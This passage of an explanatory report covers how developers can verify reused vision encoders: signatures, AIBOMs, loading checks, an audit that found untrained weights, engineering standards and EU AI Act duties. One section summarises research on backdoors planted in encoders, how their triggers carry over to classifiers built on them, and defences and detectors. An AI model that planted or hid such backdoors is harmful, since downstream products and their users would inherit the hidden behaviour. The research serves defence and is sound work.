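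A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that could be applied to an encoder.

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file, including the weights and the image-processing settings.
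2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs it.
4. It publishes the signature as a separate file, which works for any model format.
5. The developer checks the signature and decides whether to trust the signer.
6. The developer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the check has failed.

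Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine genuine weights with a genuine but outdated settings file, and both signatures would still be valid.

An attacker who steals a private key can sign malicious files, so the OpenSSF standard also supports certificates that expire quickly. If the publisher signs a model only on release, verifying the signature can't detect a change that an insider made between training and release. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises publishers to sign as early as possible, and users to verify the signature just before loading the model.

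An attestation is a signed claim about a file. It might give the file's hash, describe how the publisher made the model, or report a property such as a test score, so it could also carry the results of an encoder audit. The signature shows that nobody has changed the claim since it was signed. It also shows who made the claim, so users know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false. It doesn't show that the claim is true, and the coalition notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

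Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF standard to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can verify a model with a free tool. This shows that signing is practical for a large publisher, but not how many users check the signatures.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly find out whether a newly discovered fault affects its products. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models and datasets. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a basic set of fields. For a model, these include its name, version, hash, licence, supplier, original developer and lineage (the earlier models it came from). For a dataset, they include its source and the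 sensitivity of its contents.

Lineage is especially useful for a shared encoder. If an auditor finds that an encoder can't distinguish open van doors from closed ones, a company could search its AIBOMs for the encoder's hash, but it would miss fine-tuned copies, whose hashes differ. It could also miss exact copies packed inside larger files, such as Gemma 4's audio encoder inside EmbeddingGemma 2, if the AIBOM lists only a hash of the whole model. A lineage field or a separate hash for each component would reveal these embedded copies.

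The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI. SPDX can record a model's limitations, performance metrics and data preparation. CycloneDX has a model-card section for performance results, intended uses and technical limitations. Neither format requires anyone to fill in these fields or check their contents.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, in *TAIBOM*, criticise both formats for not cryptographically linking a model's weights to the data and code that produced them. Their own system signs each dataset, program and set of weights and records how they are connected, though they point out that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure. Their comparison is not independent, since they developed a competing system. A publisher can also partly make up for the missing link by signing a CycloneDX file separately.

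AIBOM adoption is at an earlier stage than model signing adoption. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for creating AIBOMs, that at least two open-source projects exist, and that more than one major contractor claims to use AIBOMs internally. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have published 48 "minimum elements", but these are optional, so a buyer who asks for an AIBOM can't be sure what it will contain.

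The table matches each tool to the claims it can support.

| Tool | Integrity | Origin | Loading | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes | Shows who signed | No | No |
| Attestation about training | Yes | Gives the signer's account | No | No |
| AIBOM | If signed and with hashes | Lists reported sources | No | Can carry test results |
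| Test of the installed encoder's output | No | No | Yes | No |
| Encoder audit and system tests | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, for the conditions tested |

### An encoder that probably ran with untrained weights

*Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) shows why loading needs its own check. The paper re-examines Sánchez Andreu's earlier claim that training on signals from gravitational-wave detectors helped a frozen encoder to recognise wear in machine bearings from their vibrations. In one test, the encoder separated late-life recordings from early ones with an AUROC of 0.982. An encoder with the same architecture but trained on ImageNet scored 0.652.

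The saved file contained the trained weights inside a larger structure that also held items such as class names. When Sánchez Andreu loaded the inner part, every weight went to the right place. When he loaded the outer structure with a setting that tolerates mismatches, the software reported 311 missing entries and left almost the whole network at its random starting values. A log from the original work recorded 309 missing entries.

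The stored vectors are further evidence of the same mistake. Their median length was about 4 × 10⁻¹², compared with 15.2 for the ImageNet encoder. Untrained networks also produced vectors with lengths around 10⁻¹², while the correctly loaded encoder produced lengths near 7 even for blank inputs. This evidence is very strong, but it isn't proof because the script that created the vectors is missing. Sánchez Andreu withdrew the claim that gravitational-wave training explained the result.

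#### How an untrained encoder could score 0.98

The wear detector measured how unusual each vector z was compared with vectors from healthy bearings, using the Mahalanobis distance:

S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average healthy vector and Σ describes how healthy vectors vary. In one dimension, the score is the number of standard deviations between a reading and the average. If healthy readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 scores 3. Multiplying every reading by 10⁻¹² leaves the score at 3 because the average and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so tiny vectors can work as well as large ones.

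An untrained network also responds differently to different inputs, and the detector could use those differences. A second set of near-zero vectors scored 0.981 on the same test. The task was also fairly easy, since a simple measure of vibration strength scored 0.913 without any encoder.

#### Checks that would have caught it

| Check | Likely result in this case |
|---|---|
| File hash or signature | Pass, because the file was intact |
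| AIBOM | Lists the intended encoder |
| Accuracy on the task | 0.98, apparently excellent |
| Strict loading, which stops if any weight is missing | Stops with an error |
| Comparison with known output vectors | Fails, because the lengths differ by a factor of more than a trillion |
| The same test with random weights | A similar score, showing that training was not the cause |

Strict loading takes almost no effort, but it can't detect every mistake. The weights might load correctly while the software resizes images differently, which can noticeably worsen factory inspection. A better check is for the publisher to supply a few test images with their expected vectors, and for the developer to run those images through the installed system. The developer should compare the vectors' lengths as well as their cosine similarity, which ignores length. Small differences are normal because different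 hardware rounds numbers differently.

The same audit found another problem with the evidence of fitness. In a different bearing experiment, the system had appeared to give a median warning of 190 minutes before failure. But the original method treated the first 20% of each bearing's life as its healthy period, which nobody could know in advance, and the alarms came almost immediately after that period ended. With a fixed healthy period, the encoder's median warning was 1.5 minutes, compared with 74 minutes for ten simple vibration measurements.

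### Faults that someone planted

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. If someone plants one in an encoder, classifiers built on the encoder can inherit it and still perform normally on ordinary images. A signature gives no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) warn in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors.

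In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often backdoors planted in encoders carried over to new classifiers trained on them. Without a defence, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in ten of the 17 combinations of attack and dataset they tested, but less than 10% of the time in two.

Many earlier defences are designed for developers who can train the whole network. They worked poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained only the last layers, as developers do with a frozen encoder. Their own defence resets and retrains the parts of the encoder that contribute least to the new task. This reduced the trigger's success rate to below 4% in all 17 combinations. Ordinary accuracy rose in 13 combinations and fell by as much as 13 points in the other four.

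These results are encouraging, but the main tests used small encoders, and attackers may adapt to a published defence. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) cites evidence that existing defences are often insufficient against attackers who adapt. The repair also changes the encoder, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and earlier audit results may no longer apply.

Detecting a backdoor before reuse is also difficult. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that few defences exist for vision encoders, and that most need the encoder's training data, which developers rarely have. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for encoders trained on images and text that achieved an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 models, some with backdoors and some without. The paper also found features in OpenAI's original CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them.

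A detector that scores well in such a test can still raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose it catches 90% of compromised encoders and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If ten out of 1,000 public encoders are compromised, it flags nine of those and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. A developer might use the detector's warnings to choose encoders for closer inspection, but not as proof of tampering.

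### Assumptions of use

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide whether a component made for one purpose is safe for another. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 after engineers misjudged this. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4 that stored a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value never reached that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

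Ariane 5's guidance software was intact, came from a known supplier and ran as its developers had written it, so it would have passed checks of integrity, origin and loading. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit on the rocket's expected trajectory. Such a test would have revealed the fault.

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers components that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle will use them. The standard's term for such a component is a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the company that installs the component checks whether they hold. If an assumption doesn't hold, someone has to change the component or the vehicle.

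For an encoder, the assumptions of use might be that a van door is at least 40 pixels wide after resizing, that the photograph was taken in daylight, and that the later components receive the patch tokens rather than their average. A developer whose cameras produce smaller images would then know that the published audit results don't apply.

IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, has rules for "software of unknown provenance", which means components that weren't developed for medical devices or that lack adequate development records. A public encoder would often qualify. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer has to specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs, and check whether any published faults could cause harm. An encoder audit could supply some of the faults to check.

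The hidden assumption in Ariane's software was a single number that engineers could have checked exactly, but nobody can fully describe the set of images on which an encoder works. A list of the encoder's assumptions can therefore prevent some inappropriate uses, but it can't establish that every other use is safe.

### What EU law requires of suppliers and integrators

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026, partly to clarify suppliers' duties to the companies that build on their products. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The duties described here apply to high-risk systems, such as many medical products.

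Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. It could therefore cover audit results, although the Act doesn't explicitly require an encoder audit or an AIBOM.

Under Article 25(2), if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly stated that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty also concerns complete AI systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a company that publishes only an encoder.

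The amendment made a breach of either duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. But these rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Systems already on the market generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules.

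The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards that would help companies demonstrate compliance had appeared, and it covered quality management.

#### Whether an encoder is a general-purpose model

Article 25(4) exempts publicly available components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Many of the encoders that developers reuse are openly available, so their publishers' duties may depend on whether the encoders count as general-purpose AI models.

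The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different systems. A widely reused encoder arguably fits this definition, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a narrower test based on whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video.

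A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token. An encoder with 400 million weights that processes 256 patches for each of 40 billion images would therefore use roughly:

6 × (4 × 10⁸) × 256 × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 × 10²²

A larger encoder could easily exceed the threshold, but it would still produce only vectors, so a standalone vision encoder is probably not a general-purpose model under the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, though, and a court could decide otherwise. A complete VLM that contains the encoder is much more likely to qualify as a general-purpose model.

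If this reading is right, a company that builds a high-risk product on a free encoder can't use Article 25(4) to demand information from the encoder's publisher. The company remains responsible for the finished product, so it would have to do the audit itself or find one that someone else has done.

### Cost, trade secrets and paper compliance

Signing an encoder is inexpensive. An encoder with 1.8 billion weights takes up about 3.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an ordinary computer can hash that in seconds. AIBOMs take more work, especially if every customer wants a different format. Friedman and Leiserson therefore propose agreeing on a short common list of fields before governments require AIBOMs. In the meantime, buyers could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory, as the payment-card industry already does for software. Testing an encoder for a new use is probably the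 largest expense, but a single audit could serve several developers with similar needs.

Suppliers may also refuse to disclose their training data. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat it as a trade secret, so the fields for origin and lineage will often be empty for the most widely used models. They recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown" instead of omitting the field. An independent assessor could confirm a specific fact, such as whether the training data included a hospital's X-rays, without publishing the data. A supplier can share audit results without revealing training data, but a buyer may then be unable to tell whether the encoder was trained on the test images.

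The third worry, a serious one, is that companies will fill in forms without making their products safer. The bearing encoder could have had a valid signature and a complete AIBOM while running with random weights. Signed claims make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement, and contracts can set penalties, but neither helps when a claim is true but irrelevant to the product. The best remedy is to favour entries that the buyer can test, such as expected output vectors, over general statements that the supplier has validated the model.

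### An AIBOM entry with audit results

The following entry describes an invented encoder for systems that check whether van doors are open.

| Field | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name and role | VanView-L 1.2, vision encoder | Confirm that this is the intended version |
| Integrity | Hashes of the weights and image-processing settings | Recompute the hashes |
| Supplier and origin | Downloaded from a public model site; trained by Example Labs | Check the signature |
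| Lineage | Fine-tuned from a public CLIP-type encoder | Look for faults reported in the earlier encoder |
| Training data | Two billion captioned web images; sources undisclosed | Treat the sources as a known unknown |
| Loading test | Ten images and their expected vectors | Run the images through the installed system |
| Assumptions of use | Daylight; doors at least 40 pixels wide; patch tokens kept separate | Compare them with the planned product |
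| Audit result | Open or closed door: 91% correct on 1,000 photographs (95% interval 89% to 93%); 56% with random weights | Repeat the test on the product's own images |
| Not tested | Night scenes and partly hidden doors | Test these before relying on the encoder |
| Auditor | An independent laboratory, November 2026 | Check the signature on the results |

The fields from name to training data follow Friedman and Leiserson's proposal. The other fields are additions that would help someone reuse a frozen encoder. Existing formats could carry most of them. Tan and colleagues propose putting a summary of test results in a signed CycloneDX file and using it to decide automatically whether to accept a model, block it or hold it for review. They have not yet evaluated this system.

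The audit result should include the hashes of both the weights and the image-processing settings, because a change to either could make the result out of date. It should also identify the exact test images and the type of probe, so that another team can repeat the test. A figure of 91% alone would be much less useful, because the developer couldn't tell whether the auditor had tested large doors in bright sunlight or small ones at the edge of a crowded street.
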